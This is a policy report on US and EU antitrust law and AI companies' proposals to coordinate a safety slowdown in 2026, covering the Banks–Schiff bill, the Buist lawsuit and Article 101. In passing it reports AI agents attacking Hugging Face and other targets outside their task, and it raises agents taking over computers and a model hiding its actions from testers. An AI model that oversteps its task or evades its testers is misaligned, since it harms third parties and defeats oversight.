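| NCRPA notice of a joint venture | Companies file within 90 days of signing and need no approval | Courts must use the rule of reason | Ordinary instead of triple damages |
| NCRPA notice by a standards body | The body files within 90 days of starting work and needs no approval | The same, but only for the body | The same, but only for the body |

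To get a business review letter, a company describes its plan and asks for the Justice Department's "current enforcement intentions", according to the department's *What Is A Business Review?*. The company must hand over everything relevant, and officials can make their own enquiries. They may say that they do not intend to challenge the plan, say that they might, or decline to state a position. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a company can rely only on a signed letter, not on an oral assurance. The letter describes only present intentions, which a later administration could change. White & Case calls the result "de facto immunity" from criminal prosecution, but notes that in civil cases a letter can only help to persuade.

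Companies used the Antitrust Division's business review procedure infrequently in the years before the pandemic. On 8 July 2026 the Division announced that it would restart the procedure, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). Reviews can be fast if officials make them a priority. In 2020 the Division promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information, according to Lathrop GPM's *Antitrust Division’s Expedited Review of Business Conduct Related to COVID-19*.

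A fast track for AI safety would need technical experts as well as lawyers. If Alder and Maple claimed that a flaw made a three-month delay necessary, antitrust officials would have to find out whether the flaw was serious and whether three weeks would be enough. They could ask CAISI, but the Division does not appear to have published a procedure for this. Under federal rules, if a plan needs a regulator's approval, the Division normally waits for that approval before reviewing the plan. The same order could apply to AI if Congress created a safety regulator that approved joint plans.

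The FTC's commissioners issue advisory opinions on questions that are new or especially important, and their staff answer the rest. A staff opinion does not bind the commissioners, and neither type of opinion binds the Justice Department.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) offers some protection from private plaintiffs, and a plaintiff who brings a frivolous case may have to pay the companies' legal costs. The Act suits planned research, such as building a shared set of tests, but is less useful when an engineer needs to call a competitor the same afternoon, because its protection for joint ventures depends on a contract. It also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of the participants' products, so it probably would not cover an agreement to delay releasing them. It protects standards organisations but not the companies that take part in them,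 which have the most money to lose.

The lawyer Evan Miller is more positive about these options, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests. His argument is convincing for incident reports and common tests, but for an agreed delay, the available routes either leave the companies open to private lawsuits or do not apply.

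### What researchers proposed

The argument that antitrust law could get in the way of AI safety predates the bill by several years. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues looked for ways to check developers' claims about their systems. They recommended that developers share more information about AI incidents, partly through joint channels, and wanted a developer to be able to check that its competitors were not cutting corners. Both ideas require rivals to talk to each other, and the paper includes an appendix on cooperation and antitrust law.

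Haydn Belfield, one of the main authors, returned to the problem in 2021 with Shin-Shin Hua. Their article *AI & Antitrust* examined proposals for cooperation between AI companies, mainly under EU competition law, and ways to reduce the legal tensions.

Later work paid more attention to how company lawyers behave. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance or legal protection, cautious lawyers would be unlikely to let ordinary employees cooperate much with their counterparts at other companies. Researchers may therefore decide not to contact those counterparts even if their own company never breaks the law or receives a warning.

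Felstead brought these concerns together in November 2025. He doubts that most safety work would break existing law, but thinks fear of an investigation is enough to discourage it. He makes three main proposals.

Congress could amend the NCRPA to cover pauses. Companies could then limit output if they showed that this was linked to reducing a risk and if the process was transparent, limited in time and open to review. Felstead wants narrow triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, but leaves open who would decide whether a trigger had been met. The companies would have a stake in that decision, and antitrust officials cannot test models. CAISI can, but it might lose access to developers' models if it turned down their requests.

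Since 2015, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has let companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. In May 2025, the Law Reform Institute, a policy group, drafted a similar exemption for the risks of advanced AI models, which Felstead supports. The draft covered information and assistance but did not mention agreements to delay a model. Such protection can be temporary. ArcaMax reports that political objections have held up long-term renewal of the 2015 law.

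The agencies could write new guidelines promising to leave certain safety projects alone, or at least to judge them under the rule of reason. They could do this without Congress, which Felstead worries is too divided to act. But the next administration could withdraw the guidelines, as happened to earlier ones in 2024, and a private plaintiff could sue despite them. Guidelines also could not overturn the 1978 ruling, so they would be a weak basis for a joint delay.

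The evidence that antitrust law is holding back safety work comes mostly from the companies. Just Security cites public appeals from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and employees' private accounts of what their lawyers tell them. These sources are well placed to know, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep their failures secret, and they can use antitrust law as a respectable excuse. The article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Clearer rules would therefore probably lead to more sharing, but perhaps less than their supporters expect.

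### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led the House version, which had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors, and writers from the institute argued for the bill in Just Security.

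The sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against China. Senator Adam Schiff's office's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) begins with Chinese laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. But the bill covers six kinds of risk, several of which have no necessary connection to another country:

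- theft, copying or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that makes it substantially harder for people to monitor, control or shut it down
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
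- weak security that could lead to any of these, or that lets one of the four countries gain access

Under the bill, companies could exchange information and help each other with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI. In both cases, they would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The bill's definition of that phrase allows other purposes no more than an insubstantial part. A company that receives information would need internal controls to limit the use of that information for anything else.

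#### What Alder and Maple would have to do

Under the bill, Alder and Maple could agree to delay two models that might help people build cyber weapons. They would first have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they could begin the same day without waiting for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for the delay.

If a customer sued, the companies would have to prove that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. An email in which a manager welcomes three more months of sales from the old model would make this harder to prove. The bill gives companies that succeed a complete defence, but it does not prevent lawsuits. The defence also applies against the FTC and, for the most part, under state antitrust law. Neither a business review letter nor the NCRPA offers as much protection.

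The attorney general could ask a court to stop the delay if the companies failed to prove their case. Even if they succeeded, a court could stop the delay if the attorney general showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by giving Chinese developers time to catch up. Harm to customers would not be enough. Courts now refuse to let safety justify a loss of competition, but under the bill they would compare one safety risk with another without considering the loss of competition.

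#### Who would check the danger

The bill does not require anyone to consult CAISI, although the attorney general would need technical evidence to show that a delay increases risk. The Antitrust Division could use a company's notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to pursue one. It could probably show CAISI the notice for that purpose, but CAISI could not use it to plan its own tests. The public could not see the notice.

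The FTC would lose influence too. In June 2026 Latta submitted an amendment on the same subject to the House Rules Committee. It denied companies protection if the attorney general or the FTC found that they were acting in bad faith. The July bill gives neither agency that power and does not mention a role for the FTC.

Congress has written a more cautious exemption before. A provision of the U.S. Code on medicines and vaccines for public health emergencies required companies to submit a written agreement and explain why they needed to cooperate. The attorney general decided whether to approve it in consultation with the FTC's chair, and the health secretary also had a role. A similar procedure for AI would let CAISI check the danger before a delay began. It would also be slower, so Congress could reasonably require it for long delays and let companies share urgent warnings immediately.

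#### Limits on abuse

The bill lists conduct that stays illegal, including price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanging information about prices. The list applies only to the part of the bill about sharing information and assistance, although *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes it as a strict guardrail for the whole bill. For agreed delays, a court would have to rely on the "exclusive purpose" test. Under that test, a deal would probably stay illegal if Alder delayed its coding model and Maple delayed its medical one so that each had a market to itself, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the list to agreed delays.

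The text would require companies to notify the Justice Department only before coordinated delays and other limits on AI, so two companies could share information for years without telling anyone. The sponsors' summary is also broader than the text here, because it suggests that companies would have to give notice before any coordinated action.

Google and several AI safety groups supported the bill. So did Gail Slater, the former head of the Antitrust Division, who said that sharing information between rivals can harm competition but thought the exemption was written well enough to keep that risk small. Her statement was about companies coordinating their defences against foreign adversaries, and in it she did not discuss an agreement between the largest American developers to slow down. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that by September Anthropic's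 chief executive was urging such an agreement and asking for a narrow antitrust waiver.

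## September–December 2026: American AI companies propose slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together and asked the US government to make that legal. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming the companies had already agreed to slow down. American officials were suspicious of Amodei's request, and by early December Congress had not passed an exemption. OpenAI proposed shared limits anyway, and members of Congress put forward bills that would let a new regulator block dangerous models.

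### Amodei's three steps

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about their dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

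He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work on its premises, with access close to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops and could publish their findings.

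The second step worries antitrust lawyers, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it were "legally challenging". Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" them to talk. Officials would not need to take part in the talks, but they would have to issue a narrow antitrust exemption for certain conversations about safety.

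A mediator would hear what the companies discuss and could stop them if they moved on to launch dates or prices. If officials only granted permission, the companies would decide for themselves which topics counted as safety. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but that would not show whether the promise was good for customers.

Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is much of why the idea appeals to people who worry about AI risk, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. But competition law relies on the threat of losing customers to make companies improve their products, and a pacing agreement would weaken that threat.

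### OpenAI's replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published the essay. In July, more than a thousand people at AI companies, including theirs, had already asked for a way to control the pace. They mentioned the "intense competitive pressure" on any company that might want to slow down by itself.

*OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI wanted Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown would be illegal. Altman said the same day that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. So this work began before Amodei's essay.

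Lehane described the collaboration as work on safety. He argued that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption, and pointed out that competitors in aviation have cooperated on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

Aviation is a good comparison for sharing incident reports, which American AI companies can probably do under existing law, but a weaker one for a slowdown. Airlines tell each other about near misses, but they don't make agreements about how quickly to improve their service. American airlines and aircraft makers also do much of their joint safety work with the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether a new type of aircraft may carry passengers. No American agency has similar authority over AI models.

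### The claim in *Buist v. Anthropic*

The customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. They live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They argue that Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance, and that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the deal "in public". They cite no internal emails, secret witnesses or minutes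 of meetings.

The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for an exemption as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They also point out that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down.

They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies agree to hold back together so that none has to answer for its own choice. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and they do not claim that the companies invented the safety concerns. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

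They claim that subscribers get less for their money. Suppose an agreement delays a better model by three months, and that model would have been worth $5 a month more to each subscriber. Each subscriber loses $15 and could claim $45 once damages are tripled, so ten million subscribers could claim $450 million. The three months and the $5 would be hard to prove, since nobody can observe how fast the companies would have moved without the alleged agreement.

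### The likely defences

The companies will probably start by denying that they agreed to anything. A chief executive can agree that the industry should slow down without promising that their own company will. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, judges have dismissed antitrust complaints at an early stage if the alleged facts fit independent decisions just as well as a conspiracy. The plaintiffs need to get past that stage to see the companies' internal documents.

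Older case law gives them some support. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each received the same letter proposing restrictions on cinemas and had then adopted them. Competitors can therefore join an illegal plan by knowingly accepting an invitation, without meeting to discuss it. But the distributors had changed how they did business, which is much stronger evidence of a conspiracy than public support for an essay.

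Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that three of the companies were in contact. But it is evidence only of joint safety work, which could have been an exchange of test results. He did not name SpaceXAI as a partner, so the case against that company seems to rest mainly on Musk's reply.

The request for an exemption also helps both sides. The plaintiffs treat it as a sign of guilt, but a company may ask for permission because it has not started cooperating yet. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait makes this harder for OpenAI to argue than for Anthropic, unless he meant only cooperation that is already legal.

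The companies could also rely on their right to lobby. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that competitors may jointly ask the government for laws that would restrict competition. This should protect the request for an exemption and the campaign for AI rules, but it would not protect a private deal to slow down in the meantime. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs have prepared for this defence and say they do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

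The timing of the suit also weakens the plaintiffs' claim for damages, which requires an actual loss. They sued six days after the essay, when subscribers had hardly had time to lose anything. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so that part of the case may be easier.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to slow down, the companies will struggle to defend it on safety grounds because of the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers. The court hearing the case does not appear to have ruled on any of these points by early December.

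### How officials responded

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke about the companies' requests at Georgetown University on 15 September. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic directly, and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. He argued that new regulations could keep small competitors out and that an antitrust exemption would let the large companies stop competing with each other, so everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both.

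Two days later, "a top U.S. official" was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That is close to the antitrust agencies' usual practice of judging specific plans, and the companies had not published one.

By early October the administration was less patient. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption. "Moat-digging" is business slang for building defences against competitors. Law360 describes the exemption as "broad", whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Both descriptions could be fair, because an exemption for only a few conversations could still include one about how quickly to improve AI,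 which is one of the most important ways these companies compete.

Trump, meanwhile, had preferred to let companies regulate themselves. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Most of the accord raises few antitrust problems because each company can improve its own controls without involving its rivals.

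The accord also could not protect companies from antitrust liability if they went further and agreed to slow down. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government officials knew of it and tacitly approved. AI companies would need a statute exempting them, even if the White House supported their agreement.

The officials' public comments were mostly about the companies' motives. There is no sign that any of them had asked CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, whether a slowdown was necessary or how long it should last. Ferguson could worry about barriers to entry without consulting CAISI, but an official who wanted to know whether the companies were exaggerating the danger would need to ask someone who had tested the models, and CAISI was the obvious choice.

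### A common measure of AI progress

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

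Companies can only keep to a limit if they can measure what it restricts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models.

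Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A model could become much better at breaking into computers through this training without becoming better at predicting text.

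Kaplan's objections were technical, but a competition authority would also question how a limit on perplexity would affect competition. The limit would most restrict a company whose strength is training models to predict text, and would hardly affect a rival that gets most of its progress from reinforcement learning. The companies choosing the measure would know which of them it favoured. Steel conduit makers exploited a similar opportunity in 1980, when they packed a standards meeting with people who voted against approving plastic conduit.

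Someone would also have to decide when a company's safeguards were adequate. If its competitors decided, they could keep its next product off the market. If a public body decided, the limit would work much like a licence.

Publishing figures is safer under antitrust law than exchanging them privately, because customers and small developers see them too. But public figures would let each company check whether the others were keeping to a limit, and competitors need that kind of check to make an illegal agreement last. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could try to add both documents to their case, arguing that one is another offer and the other a partial acceptance.

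### The case for a narrow exemption

Supporters of an exemption can argue that competition is part of the danger. Alder and Maple, the two hypothetical developers, may both believe their next models need two more months of testing. If neither trusts the other to wait, both may launch early. An agreement would solve this, but under the 1978 ruling only Congress can make an exception for it.

The companies also learn about new dangers first. If Alder finds that its model can hide its actions from its testers, Maple may need to act the same week. A new regulator could take years to set up, but the Banks–Schiff bill would let the two companies start a joint delay as soon as they notified the Antitrust Division.

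Ferguson objects that established companies would use an exemption to protect themselves. According to a post on X archived by the newsletter The Code, Anthropic answers that it tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. It cites as one example a California AI safety law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's preferred pacing would restrict the very best models but not those catching up.

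This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the leaders want to keep competitors out, because a limit on the leaders alone would help challengers close the gap. It doesn't answer the plaintiffs in *Buist*, who are the leaders' customers and would still have to wait longer for better models. The leaders might also save money if they no longer had to race each other.

The other problem is who decides. Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom, but asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei is sincere, but an exemption would also cover executives who are not.

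### The case for guidance without an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. It published the results on 17 November in *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful.

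The Chamber quotes seven anonymous answers and describes the majority as "most respondents", without a figure, so the survey is weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general believe and is more useful for its arguments. The experts also had to choose between two options, the second of which combined guidance with an exemption, although several wanted guidance without an exemption.

Several of the experts distrusted Congress. One thought a single exemption covering every case was unlikely to be coherent or good for competition. Another worried that technical progress would soon make a statute obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. A third pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. The experts wanted the agencies to answer companies' questions about specific plans, and one asked for prompt business review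 letters from the Justice Department or advisory opinions from the FTC.

This would suit most safety cooperation. For example, Alder and Maple could describe a plan to share incident reports, and the Justice Department could tell them which details to leave out.

Guidance would not help much with a slowdown. It does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*, and the agencies would still have to apply the 1978 ruling. One expert supported review letters but wanted more confidence in how "today's antitrust agencies" would handle them. Even an agency that wanted to help might only be able to tell Alder and Maple that their agreed delay was too risky.

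Many of the experts may find that result acceptable. If two competitors cannot justify a delay under existing law, they can each delay on their own or ask the government to require it.

### The case for public rules

One expert in the Chamber's survey opposed an exemption and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because the large developers had shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also criticizes the companies, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse", and discusses how to structure AI safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

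A company does not break antitrust law by obeying a public rule, and such rules can also bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. If Alder and Maple agreed to wait two months, a third developer could launch in the meantime and take their customers. A regulator could make all three wait, demand their test results, and explain its decision to Congress and the courts.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most capable models. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. If Congress set the pace itself, the companies would have much less need for an antitrust exemption.

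But rules can protect the companies they regulate, which was the other half of Ferguson's complaint. If a limit turns out to be unnecessary, it may also be harder to remove from law than from a private agreement. And a regulator needs support from the White House, where, according to Kitson, Trump had dismissed warnings about existential threats as made up.

The three approaches would give the main decisions to different people.

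| Approach | Who decides whether a limit is needed for safety | Who judges its effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| An exemption like the one in the Banks–Schiff bill | The companies, though a judge can review their decision if someone sues | Nobody, because a loss of competition would not make the delay illegal |
| Guidance without an exemption | The companies, when they design their plan | The FTC or Justice Department, and a judge if someone sues |
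| Public rules | Congress or a safety regulator | Congress when it writes the law; afterwards, an antitrust agency only if the law gives it a role |

None of the three automatically brings a safety body and an antitrust agency together, but Congress could add coordination to any of them. An exemption could require both CAISI and the Antitrust Division to approve long delays. With guidance, the agencies could agree to consult CAISI when they review a plan. A new regulator could be required to ask the FTC how a limit would affect small developers, and to publish the answer.

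### The bills in Congress

The Banks–Schiff bill had the best chance of passing soon. Kitson reported in mid-September that it was said to be part of a defence bill, and Congress was still working on its annual defence bill in early December. He described the provision as a limited exemption for sharing data about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, whereas the version introduced in July also covered agreed delays. If the defence bill includes only the information-sharing part, it would help with incident reports but leave a pacing agreement as risky as before.

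Three other proposals would regulate AI companies directly. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
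- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

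The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wanted, but would put officials in charge. Its evaluators would work for the government, so a company could not choose them. A growth limit imposed under the Act would not require an agreement between competitors, which would avoid the main problem in *Buist*.

The main provisions of the three bills give these decisions to the Commerce Department regulator and give the FTC and the Justice Department no role. The new regulator would have testers in its own department, because CAISI is already there, but the antitrust agencies are outside it. Unless the regulator had to consult them, it could set a limit that suits the largest companies and learn of the problem only when a smaller company complained. The antitrust agencies could do little by then, because companies would be obeying the law.

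Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

OpenAI lobbied for several of the more moderate proposals while it worked with its competitors. It supported frameworks from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, and a Senate initiative involving John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Ferguson was suspicious of this kind of lobbying combined with cooperation between competitors, though a company that sincerely feared its own products might also do both.

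Even a law passed quickly might come too late for the danger Amodei described, which he thought could arrive within six to twelve months of September 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, companies that wanted to slow down would have to do so separately or risk another lawsuit.

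## September–December 2026: The EU and Britain respond to calls for a slowdown

Four days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss it. The next day, the EU's antitrust chief said competition between AI companies reduces risk. An agreement to slow down could be treated as a cartel under EU law even if Congress made it legal in the United States, and companies can no longer ask the Commission for an exemption. In Britain, a minister could grant an exemption. Several European AI companies oppose a slowdown because they think it would protect their American competitors.

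### Von der Leyen's invitation

Von der Leyen made her offer on 16 September in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She said she would invite "the main frontier labs" to discuss how the EU could support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The phrase comes from Amodei's essay. She argued that if the people who build AI think it is time to slow down on models that improve themselves, the EU should think so too.

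*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) collected reactions to the speech. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute was unhappy to hear Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found the speech unusually direct about the dangers. But he thought the EU still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for a system that nobody can show to be under human control.

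Von der Leyen did not explain what support she meant. The Commission could help companies test their models, pass technical warnings between them, or propose a law. It could also encourage them to agree on a pace, which would raise the most serious competition problem. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists pledges from the speech, including the meeting and further work with other countries on evaluating models. None of the pledges on AI mentions competition law.

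Von der Leyen also gave no date for the promised meeting with AI companies and did not name the companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). There is no public sign that the meeting had taken place by early December, or that DG COMP, the Commission's competition department, helped plan it. EU leaders held their first AI summit in Dublin in November, but this was a separate briefing for governments. They heard from Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*).

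If the meeting goes ahead, a DG COMP official could stop the companies from discussing launch dates. The companies could not defend themselves by saying von der Leyen had invited them. In 2001, after mad cow disease had caused beef sales to collapse, French farmers and slaughterhouses agreed to set minimum prices and halt imports. France's agriculture minister had encouraged the deal. The Commission still fined their federations, although it reduced the fines because of the crisis and the minister's involvement. The EU courts agreed that the deal was illegal.

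### What the antitrust chief said

On 17 September the EU's antitrust chief said that competition mitigates the risks of AI and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, Law360 reports. There are good arguments for the first claim. Customers can leave a company whose model leaks their data. If Europe's hospitals use five different models, a flaw in one will affect fewer of them. Competitors also have a reason to find and publicise each other's faults. The CMA made a similar argument in 2024. Both arguments are limited by the fact that competition can also tempt companies to cut their tests short.

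The two statements are compatible if von der Leyen wants public rules, or wants each company to slow down independently. If the law required all companies to pass the same test before a launch, they could still compete to build the best model that passes. But if she wants competitors to agree on a pace, she would be encouraging an agreement that DG COMP might have to investigate. She could not decide such a case alone, because the commissioners make decisions collectively.

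The Commission soon supported an approach that fits both statements. On 22 September it joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Companies could obey such rules without making any agreement with each other.

### How EU law treats an agreed delay

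Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development", as a pacing agreement would.

The Commission has enforced this part of the rule against carmakers. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as a standard opening for the tank that holds the cleaning fluid. Alder and Maple, the two hypothetical AI developers, could probably share a safety test on similar grounds, but agreeing on when to release their next models would be much riskier.

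Being American would not protect Alder and Maple from EU competition law. In 1988 the Court of Justice applied that law to foreign producers of wood pulp who sold to European customers. Some of them argued that American law exempted export cartels. The Court saw no conflict, because American law allowed such cartels but did not require anyone to form one. The same reasoning would apply to the Banks–Schiff bill, which would let American companies agree on delays. Alder and Maple could comply with the bill and still each face an EU fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. They could try to avoid a fine by releasing their models in Europe on time, but that would defeat the purpose of the delay.

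The Court has sometimes accepted that a restriction serves a legitimate public aim, for example when the Dutch bar stopped lawyers from going into partnership with accountants. In 2023 it ruled that this argument is unavailable if an agreement is harmful to competition by its nature. An agreed delay would probably fall into that category, so Alder and Maple would have to rely on the exception in Article 101(3). EU law is more generous than American law here, because companies can use the exception to defend any kind of agreement, whereas American judges condemn some agreements without considering the reasons for them.

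### The four conditions for an exception

Suppose Alder and Maple discover that their next models can help criminals write malicious software, and agree to wait three months while they fix this. If the Commission investigates, they have to prove that the delay meets all four conditions in Article 101(3).

**The delay must bring a real benefit.** The treaty requires an agreement to improve production or distribution, or to promote technical or economic progress. A safer model could count as a better product. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement by washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient machines, partly because this would reduce pollution. Unlike those companies, Alder and Maple would be holding back their best products. They would need to show what is wrong with the models, how a three-month delay would help, and how many attacks it would probably prevent.

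**Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.** Suppose the delay costs ten million European subscribers €15 each, or €150 million in total, and removes a 1 percent chance of an attack that would cost people in the EU €40 billion. The expected benefit is €400 million, so the EU as a whole gains. But subscribers are one in 45 of the EU's 450 million people, so if the attack would hurt everyone equally, their share of the benefit is about €9 million.

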